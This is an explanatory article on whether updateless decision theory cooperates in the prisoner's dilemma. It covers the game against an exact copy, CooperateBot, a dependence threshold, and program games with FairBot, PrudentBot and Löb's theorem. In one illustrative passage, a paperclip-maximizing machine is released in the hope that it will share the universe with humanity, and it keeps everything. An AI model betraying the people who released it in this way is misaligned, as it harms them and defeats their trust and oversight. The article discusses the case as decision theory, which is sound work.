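# Whether Updateless Decision Theory Cooperates with Scripted Cooperators and Norm-Following Humans

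## The prisoner's dilemma and updateless decision theory

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Thousands of articles have since been written about the game, many of them about when, if ever, a rational player would cooperate.

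Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. An agent that follows it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, even if the two play only once and cannot communicate. Opponents that are not copies may also cooperate, such as a computer program whose only instruction is to cooperate or a person who follows a norm of cooperating. Whether a UDT agent should cooperate with them depends on why it cooperates with copies.

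### The game and its payoffs

In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. A prisoner who confesses alone goes free while the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a version without a crime. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to give the other their cap. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, but both would be happier if they swapped than if they both kept their caps.

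Numbers make the structure easier to see. In each cell of this table the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns one point more in either case, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation, and a player can see this without knowing anything about the other's preferences or intelligence. The other player can reason the same way, and two players who both accept the argument get 1 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing their choice alone. Repetition could change this, because a player might then cooperate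 in one round to secure cooperation in later ones, but the one-shot game has no later rounds.

The payoffs are utilities, which sum up everything a player cares about, including fairness, guilt and concern for the other player. This is easy to forget because the usual stories state the payoffs as years in prison or dollars. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) objected that hardly anyone is truly indifferent to the other prisoner in such a story. A person with a sense of fairness may prefer mutual cooperation to a successful betrayal, in which case her true payoffs differ from the printed ones. If the numbers in the table are dollars, a player who values a dollar in the other's pocket as much as one in her own gets 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 3 and 2 against a defector. Cooperation then dominates, so she is not in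 a prisoner's dilemma.

To remove this distraction, Yudkowsky set humanity against a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that also makes paperclips. The two sides have never interacted before and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some. If both hold back, humanity saves two billion lives and the machine gains two paperclips. If only humanity seizes, it saves three billion lives and the machine gains no paperclips. If only the machine seizes, it gains three paperclips and humanity saves no one. If both seize, humanity saves one billion lives and the machine gains one paperclip.

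These payoffs are the same 3, 2, 1 and 0. The machine feels no pain or sense of betrayal, so humanity has no reason to cooperate out of pity, and most people will want the three billion. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation (2, 2) to mutual defection (1, 1).

One commenter on the post, who had taught game theory, replied that textbooks and lectures already get this right but students mishear it. If an agent values being fair to those who are fair to it, that value belongs in the payoffs, and the game may stop being a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the table, an agent's only reason to cooperate is that it gets more of what it wants by doing so.

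### Two theories and an exact copy

The dominance argument makes it hard to see how cooperating could ever bring a higher payoff than defecting. The standard test case is a game against a copy, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with the same four payoffs. Two identical, deterministic agents play once, each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate.

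Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The copy is in another room, where the agent's act cannot affect it, so the agent holds the copy's choice fixed. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* points on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1 point.

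Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. It therefore considers how likely the opponent is to cooperate *given* each of its own acts. Against its copy, the agent gets 2 if it cooperates, because the copy certainly cooperates too, and 1 if it defects, because the copy also defects, so it cooperates. It also cooperates against an opponent that makes the same choice only 90% of the time, since cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

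Many decision theorists side with CDT here. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the game against a copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that the player would take it alone. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees a thousand dollars more. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million and that most who take both leave with a thousand, but he still considers the one-boxers irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that a theory of choice should be judged by how well its followers do, and that the predictor rewards a predicted act,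 whatever reasoning lies behind it. UDT falls on their side of the dispute. Anyone who thinks it rational to defect against a perfect copy will therefore reject UDT, regardless of how it handles other kinds of opponent.

EDT has its own problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refusing doesn't change whether it does. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to distinguish a copy or a predictor, whose behaviour follows from how the agent decides, from a lesion that merely correlates with the decision.

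Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a CDT agent is about to be copied and can first rewrite its own code, it would rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy. The rewrite causes both players to cooperate, which raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent is offered the same rewrite just after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences haven't changed, because the rewrite no longer affects the other player. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes such conflicts as dynamic inconsistency and presents UDT as a cure for them.

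### How updateless decision theory works

Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it expects to do best given its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it observes. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, including which opponent it faces.

Dai's original statement, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describes the agent as a computer program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input also receives Y, and so does any program that calls a logically equivalent routine, meaning one that always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical world as a program, or a collection of possible programs, with S running somewhere inside. The agent has preferences about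 how those programs run. It estimates how they would run for each output S could return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes.

In this procedure, the agent never discards the possibilities that its observations have excluded. Dai shows the effect with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent owns $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. Dai's agent pays, because it still counts the world in which the coin landed tails. If the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0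 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

Some months later Dai found a flaw in the 2009 version, now called UDT 1.0. It picks the best output for the one input that has arrived, and Dai had assumed that these single choices would add up to a good overall policy, but they don't always. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and must choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent's prior makes it confident that its counterpart takes the $10, it takes $10 too, because choosing $20 would get it nothing. Its counterpart can reason the same way, so both get $10 when they could have had $20. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) compares the versions of an agent in different situations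 to players who share the same preferences but can still settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

The repaired version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and always takes the $20. It works in four steps:

1. Start from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be before any observation comes in.
2. List the available policies. With two possible observations and two actions there are four.
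3. For each policy, work out the expected utility on the supposition "my procedure implements this policy".
4. Choose the policy with the highest score, then look up the action it assigns to the actual observation.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the third step as a formula:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy and *E* is a complete history of how the possible worlds might run. *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent's procedure implements *f*. The sum runs over all histories. In UDT 1.0, *M* depends on one input and one output, rather than on the whole policy *f* as in UDT 1.1.

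No one could run UDT as written. Diffractor calculates that the number of policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the agent's life. Ten rounds with two possible observations and two actions already give roughly 2 to the power of 1,000 policies. UDT is a standard for good decisions, and one can apply it by hand in small games like the prisoner's dilemma.

### Related theories and an unsolved problem

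UDT is closely related to timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). TDT is Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, and Dai wrote the 2009 post partly because TDT's details had not appeared. LessWrong describes UDT as something like a guess at those details. In FDT, which was set out in 2017, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would bring about the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare single actions in their FDT paper, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, as UDT 1.1 does. TDT and FDT grew out of causal decision theory, while Dai leaned towards the evidential way of assessing consequences. The three make up the logical decision theories, in which an agent treats its choice as settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

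Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the shared idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Someone who reads one display therefore knows what is on the other. Likewise, if two agents run the same decision procedure on the same input, someone who knows one agent's choice knows the other's, even if neither agent affects the other.

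A weakness of this idea is that the agent must compare its options by asking what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output from its actual one. Such statements, called logical counterfactuals, suppose something impossible, since the computation can no more have a different output than 6288 + 1048 can have a different sum. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory way to formalize them existed, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The gap matters little against an exact copy, because identical programs with identical inputs must give identical outputs. When the opponent only resembles the agent, it is much less clear which facts should change along with the agent's choice and which should stay fixed.

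### Why UDT cooperates with its copy

In the game against a copy, the prior assigns probability 1 to the opponent being an exact copy. The agent can make only one observation, so its policy is a single action. Both players run the same procedure. If it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it outputs "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates. It doesn't consider the payoffs of 3 and 0, since they would require two identical programs to act differently.

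The "updateless" part of the theory doesn't affect this calculation. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), updatelessness makes no difference to an agent's choice in any simple simultaneous game against a twin. UDT differs from CDT here because of the supposition in the third step, which changes the procedure's output in both rooms at once. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent cooperates out of self-interest and gives no weight to its copy's payoff.

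So the agent cooperates only because the opponent would act differently if the agent's procedure had a different output. A program that always cooperates would cooperate with a UDT agent whatever the output of that agent's procedure, and a person who cooperates out of habit or custom may do much the same. What should a UDT agent do when its opponent will cooperate regardless?

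## What UDT does against an agent that always cooperates

A UDT agent defects against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, unless something else depends on how it treats such opponents. The simplest such opponent is CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability 1 to a single game against CooperateBot, so that a policy is again just one action. If the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it outputs "defect", CooperateBot still cooperates and the agent gets 3. The agent therefore defects, by the same steps that lead it to cooperate with its copy.

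*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) explains why FDT treats a copy of itself differently from other opponents, using diagrams in which arrows run into each action from whatever determines it. When two copies play, arrows run from one decision function to both actions. When the opponent runs some other procedure (Topper's example is a CDT agent), the only arrow from the agent's decision function leads to its own action. The agent then holds the opponent's action fixed, as a CDT agent would, and defects. In general, FDT and CDT can differ only when something besides the agent's own action depends on its decision function.

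### How much dependence cooperation requires

Many opponents fall somewhere between a copy and CooperateBot. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- Defect: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Cooperating is better only if 2*p* > 1 + 2*q*, or equivalently, if *p* − *q* > 1/2. The difference *p* − *q* is the opponent's *dependence* on the agent's choice.

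| Opponent | *p* | *q* | Dependence | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot, which always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Predictor, right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Predictor, right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

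The predictors in the last two rows cooperate if they expect the agent to cooperate, and otherwise defect. Cooperating with them has higher expected utility than defecting only if they are right more than 75% of the time.

The opponent's overall rate of cooperation doesn't affect this test. The agent defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, because cooperating with either would lose it a point without changing what the bot does. It would also defect against an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.95 if the agent cooperates and 0.6 if the agent defects. That opponent cooperates more often than the 80% predictor does, whatever the agent chooses, but its dependence on the agent's choice is only 0.35.

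CDT, EDT and UDT all use this arithmetic but define *p* and *q* differently. Under CDT, *p* and *q* are always equal in a simultaneous game. Under EDT, they are ordinary conditional probabilities. Under UDT, each is the probability that the opponent cooperates on the supposition that the agent's own procedure has a given output.

For other payoffs, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses four letters: *R* for mutual cooperation, *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. In those terms, the agent should cooperate if

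*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*

If *p* and *q* are equal, this can never hold in a prisoner's dilemma, because *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*. The verdict on CooperateBot therefore doesn't rest on the particular numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0. The numbers matter once there is some dependence. If the other player's cooperation is worth the same to the agent whichever way the agent acts, the condition simplifies to

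*p* − *q* > (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

The threshold is the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff it gains from the other's cooperation, here 1 divided by 2. In games where that gain depends on the agent's own act, there is no single threshold, and the agent needs to know *p* and *q* separately.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson disagreed about whether *q* should count at all. Gauthier advocated "constrained maximization", on which a player cooperates if the other would cooperate in return. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" also requires that the other be disposed to defect if the player defects. Danielson wrote programs that approximate both strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two programs do equally well against themselves, against each other and against DefectBot. Against CooperateBot, the constrained maximizer gets 2 and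 the reciprocal cooperator gets 3. A UDT agent acts like the reciprocal cooperator here.

### The filled box and the rock

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues against the belief that agents who follow logical decision theories are friendly by nature. In its variant of Newcomb's problem, an entity called Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another. Omicron tells the agent that it may take either box or both, and that the decision about filling the first box has already been made. Because Omicron hasn't predicted anything, an agent that takes only one box in Newcomb's problem takes both here and collects $1,001,000.

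The same test explains both choices. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and *p* and *q* become the probabilities that the million is there if the agent takes one box or both. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and two are worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one is better if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.001. A predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time meets this condition, and Soares gives the same figure for an agent that values each dollar equally. This is much lower than the 75% in the prisoner's dilemma because the agent gives up only a thousand dollars for a chance at a million. Omicron's decision doesn't depend on the agent's choice at all, so the difference between *p* and *q* is zero, which is too small even for this test.

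In Soares's other example, the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and defects. Soares adds that this holds if the rock is all there is to the world, since an agent that also expects to meet opponents who care how it treats rocks could have a reason to cooperate.

A person who thinks carefully about her opponent may still be no more responsive to it than a rock. Soares imagines someone deciding whether to release a powerful machine that wants only paperclips, in the hope that it will leave humanity half the universe. She inspects its code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will share at 50%. She prefers a quarter of the universe on average to the alternatives, so she releases it. She would also have released a machine that was going to betray her, because it would have looked the same to her. Her 50% describes her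 own uncertainty. For the machine, *p* and *q* are both 1, because she releases it either way, and it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. Sharing could benefit the machine only if she were able to tell a machine that would share from one that wouldn't, and released only the former.

### What makes an agent scripted

An agent is *scripted* if its action does not depend on what the other player does or would do, or on anyone's prediction of what the other player will do. For a scripted opponent, *p* equals *q*. CooperateBot, DefectBot and the rock are scripted, and so is the woman with the machine, even though she deliberates. A scripted agent can be unpredictable. For example, a player who tosses a coin is scripted because the coin lands the same way whatever the other player chooses.

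The relevant dependence here is what Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". Causal dependence is a special case of it, as when one player watches the other move and then responds. Players can also depend on the same computation without any contact, as when two species independently develop the same decision theory. A statistical correlation is not enough, as the smoking lesion problem shows.

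A correlation could mislead a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an organiser puts CooperateBots in warm rooms and DefectBots in cold ones, and warmth makes people more inclined to cooperate. In the organiser's records, 90% of the people who cooperated had faced a CooperateBot, compared with 20% of those who defected. Anyone who took these figures for *p* and *q* would calculate 1.8 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and so cooperate. But the correlation comes from the heating. Each bot does the same thing whatever the visitor decides, so its dependence is 0 and a visitor who defects gets one more point in either room.

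### A program that returns UDT's own answer

A dispute on an online forum shows why the definition of a scripted agent can't be simplified to an agent that does the same thing against every opponent. One commenter wanted an example in which a CDT agent does better than a UDT agent even though nobody reads either agent's mind. In the first attempt, the agent plays against CooperateBot after a perfectly honest predictor announces that its opponent will make the same decision UDT would make on hearing this announcement. The commenter argued that this would induce a UDT agent to cooperate with CooperateBot. A second commenter objected that the problem was incomplete. CooperateBot always cooperates, so the announcement can be true only if UDT would cooperate too, and the first commenter hadn't specified what would happen if UDT would defect.

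The critic then replaced the announcement with a program called BOT, which contains a copy of UDT's code. BOT works out what UDT would do against BOT and does the same, whoever its actual opponent is.

For a UDT agent, playing BOT is like playing a copy of itself, because BOT's calculation gives the same answer as the agent's own procedure. The agent therefore cooperates and gets 2. But this also means BOT's calculation always ends in "cooperate", so BOT cooperates with everybody, and a CDT agent can get 3 by defecting against it.

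The critic concluded that BOT is CooperateBot written in a roundabout way, and that UDT had failed to exploit it. No one had read the agent's mind, because UDT's code is just a long number that BOT happens to contain. The critic also considered a version of BOT built around CDT. This version always defects because a CDT agent would.

| | BOT built around UDT | BOT built around CDT |
|---|---|---|
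| **UDT agent's payoff** | 2 | 1 |
| **CDT agent's payoff** | 3 | 1 |

Against either program, the CDT agent does at least as well as the UDT agent.

UDT's defenders compared different cells of the table. When each agent plays the program built around its own code, the UDT agent gets 2 and the CDT agent gets 1. The defenders also denied that BOT is CooperateBot, since BOT would defect if UDT did. One could make the critic's complaint about an ordinary copy as well, because a stranger who defected against a UDT agent's copy would get 3, while the agent itself gets only 2. The critic thought the cases were different because a different player in the game against a copy would face a different opponent, while BOT stays the same whoever plays against it.

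One defender suggested a way the agent might still get the 3 points. Suppose the real player is painted red, and BOT's calculation concerns a UDT agent painted blue. The agent could adopt the policy "cooperate if blue, defect if red". BOT would calculate that the blue agent cooperates, so it would cooperate too, and the red agent would defect. The critic worried that by this reasoning a red copy and a blue copy would fail to cooperate with each other. The defender answered that the copies would see that they were reasoning in the same way and had nothing to gain from favouring one colour.

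Finally, the critic had BOT pick such irrelevant details at random, using the agent's own prior. Under the split policy, with two equally likely colours, the real player cooperates half the time and BOT independently does the same, so the agent averages (2 + 0 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. Always cooperating earns 2, so a UDT agent goes back to cooperating.

Both sides calculated correctly but answered different questions. The critic is right that someone choosing a program to send into a world where BOT already exists should send one that defects. An agent that already runs UDT can't make that choice. For that agent, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and the most it can get is 2. For a CDT agent facing the same BOT, *p* and *q* are both 1. Dependence is therefore a relation between two players, and BOT is scripted relative to the CDT agent but not relative to the UDT agent. A complete list of BOT's moves against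 every opponent wouldn't show this, because CooperateBot's list is identical.

An agent can find the difference by reasoning about the code. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) considers programs that take no input, so their code alone fixes their output. An agent may still be able to control such a program, because the agent usually doesn't know the output in advance and can settle one relevant fact, its own decision. Nesov's agent looks for proofs of statements that connect each of its possible decisions to a result. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove that the outcome is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. The predictor's code may look nothing like the agent's, as long as the agent knows that the two give the same output.

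Nesov therefore argues that the agent should work out for itself what depends on its decision, instead of relying on whoever wrote the problem to mark where its choice enters. A UDT agent that reasons this way about BOT can derive "BOT cooperates" from "I cooperate" and "BOT defects" from "I defect". With CooperateBot, it derives "CooperateBot cooperates" from either assumption, so it defects.

### The objection that exploitation is wrong

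Defecting against someone who can be relied on to cooperate seems wrong to many people. The usual reply, following *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that the payoffs should already include any concern for the other player. If a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit them, after counting everything she cares about, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and UDT doesn't recommend defecting.

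How much concern this takes depends on its form. Suppose a player values each point the other gets as *w* points of her own. Against someone certain to cooperate, she gets 2 + 2*w* for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Against someone certain to defect, she gets 3*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting. If *w* is greater than 1/2, cooperating is better in both cases, so there is no dilemma. If *w* is 1/4, she still exploits the cooperator, because defecting gives her 3 points and cooperating gives her 2.5. But her concern lowers the dependence an opponent needs before she cooperates to 2/7, or about 0.29.

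Another player might hate betraying people without caring about their scores. If guilt takes 1.5 points off her payoff for exploiting a cooperator, she gets 1.5 for it and 2 for mutual cooperation. Her other payoffs are unchanged, so she cooperates with someone certain to cooperate and defects against someone certain to defect. If her opponent feels the same way, they are playing what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both go after it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of that game. With these payoffs, a UDT agent would cooperate with CooperateBot even though the bot's dependence is 0.

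The reply works well for the rock, which loses nothing when someone defects against it, even though the table gives it a payoff of 0. Soares says that cooperating with such an opponent is "not particularly virtuous", and that anyone who doesn't want to be treated like a rock should stop behaving like one. This is harder to accept if the cooperator is a trusting person, who has interests and may not be able to change.

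Even then, the reply only moves the moral question to the choice of payoffs. UDT takes an agent's preferences as given, so it doesn't address the objection that exploiting a trusting person is wrong even for an agent that doesn't care about her. And if whoever writes down the payoffs counts only money, the agent will exploit people whom its owner would have wanted to spare.

The reply also doesn't settle Gauthier's disagreement with Danielson, which isn't about payoffs. Even if the payoffs already include guilt, fairness and sympathy, a constrained maximizer still cooperates with CooperateBot and accepts 2 points when it could have had 3. UDT judges a policy by how much it can be expected to bring of what the agent wants, and someone who thinks cooperating here is rational rejects that standard.

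## Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The two programs read each other's source code, and each outputs "cooperate" or "defect". They play once, for the usual payoffs. So far, the values of *p* and *q* have come from the description of each opponent, but here a program has to work out from the code how its opponent will act. One can also prove which programs cooperate with their copies and which exploit CooperateBot.

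J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each studied such games in the 1980s. Both arrived at a program that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who replaces one of them with any other program gets at most 1, because the remaining CliqueBot defects. The pair is therefore what Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 called a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. CliqueBot also defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

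CliqueBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if two copies differ by even a comment in the code, they defect against each other. Each then gets 1, although both still decide in the same way.

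The program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Proofs can avoid this problem because it is often possible to prove what a program does without running it.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
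    otherwise: defect
```

PA stands for Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what programs do and about what PA itself proves. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates too, so FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves is true.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit the code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question, and around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

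In fact both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

> If PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", then PA proves φ.

According to Löb's theorem, PA proves the inner conditional only for statements φ that it also proves outright. This may be surprising, since the conditional means only that φ is true if PA proves it. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

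Suppose two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages, play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. □A means "PA proves A".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. PA can verify both from the code.
2. If PA proves A and also proves B, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
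3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA has now proved that if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains why there is no infinite regress. As Critch and colleagues describe it, the proof uses a sentence Ψ that reads "if PA proves this sentence, both programs cooperate". Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can then prove that it proves Ψ and, combining the two, prove that both programs cooperate. That proof would make them cooperate. So if PA proves Ψ, both cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

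The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues prove that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. They conjectured that FairBot would exploit such a program, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specific proof system. FairBot and this program follow the same rule with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3 and the other program gets 0.

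### PrudentBot

FairBot does worse against CooperateBot than it could. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 2 where 3 was available. FairBot checks what its opponent will do but not whether the opponent would do the same if FairBot defected. In this it resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus to which nobody owes any favours, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it:

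```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CooperateBot fails the added test because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. FairBot and PrudentBot can pass because they both defect against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails, meaning that PA has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including this false one. The search is therefore certain to fail only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and other PrudentBots would fail the DefectBot test just as CooperateBot does,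 and PrudentBot would defect against its own copies.

With PA+1, FairBot passes the DefectBot test, and PA can verify that the required proof exists in PA+1. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. These conditions are circular in the same way as those for two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. The same argument shows that two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

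The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column, assuming that searches are unlimited and that everything PA and PA+1 prove is true.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
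| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program in each column except CliqueBot's, where only another CliqueBot can get 2. No program does best against every possible opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward or punish any feature of the code it reads, including a tendency to exploit CooperateBot.

The difference between FairBot and PrudentBot could matter in a population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, none of them PrudentBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. FairBot usually ended up coexisting with CooperateBot, since each gets 2 from the other. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

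### Why PrudentBot consults a third program

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts towards DefectBot, which isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type has to include a check of this kind, using some third program. Their theorem covers "modal agents", whose actions depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. FairBot is the simplest kind, because it checks only how the opponent acts towards FairBot itself. The theorem states that if PA proves that an agent of this simplest kind cooperates with FairBot, the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

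In outline, for an agent X:

1. X's action depends only on what is provable about the statement "the opponent cooperates with X".
2. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. PA can verify this as well, so PA proves "FairBot cooperates with X".
3. PA also proves "CooperateBot cooperates with X", because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone.
4. X's one statement is therefore a theorem of PA in both games. X has nothing else to go on, so it acts the same way in both. It cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

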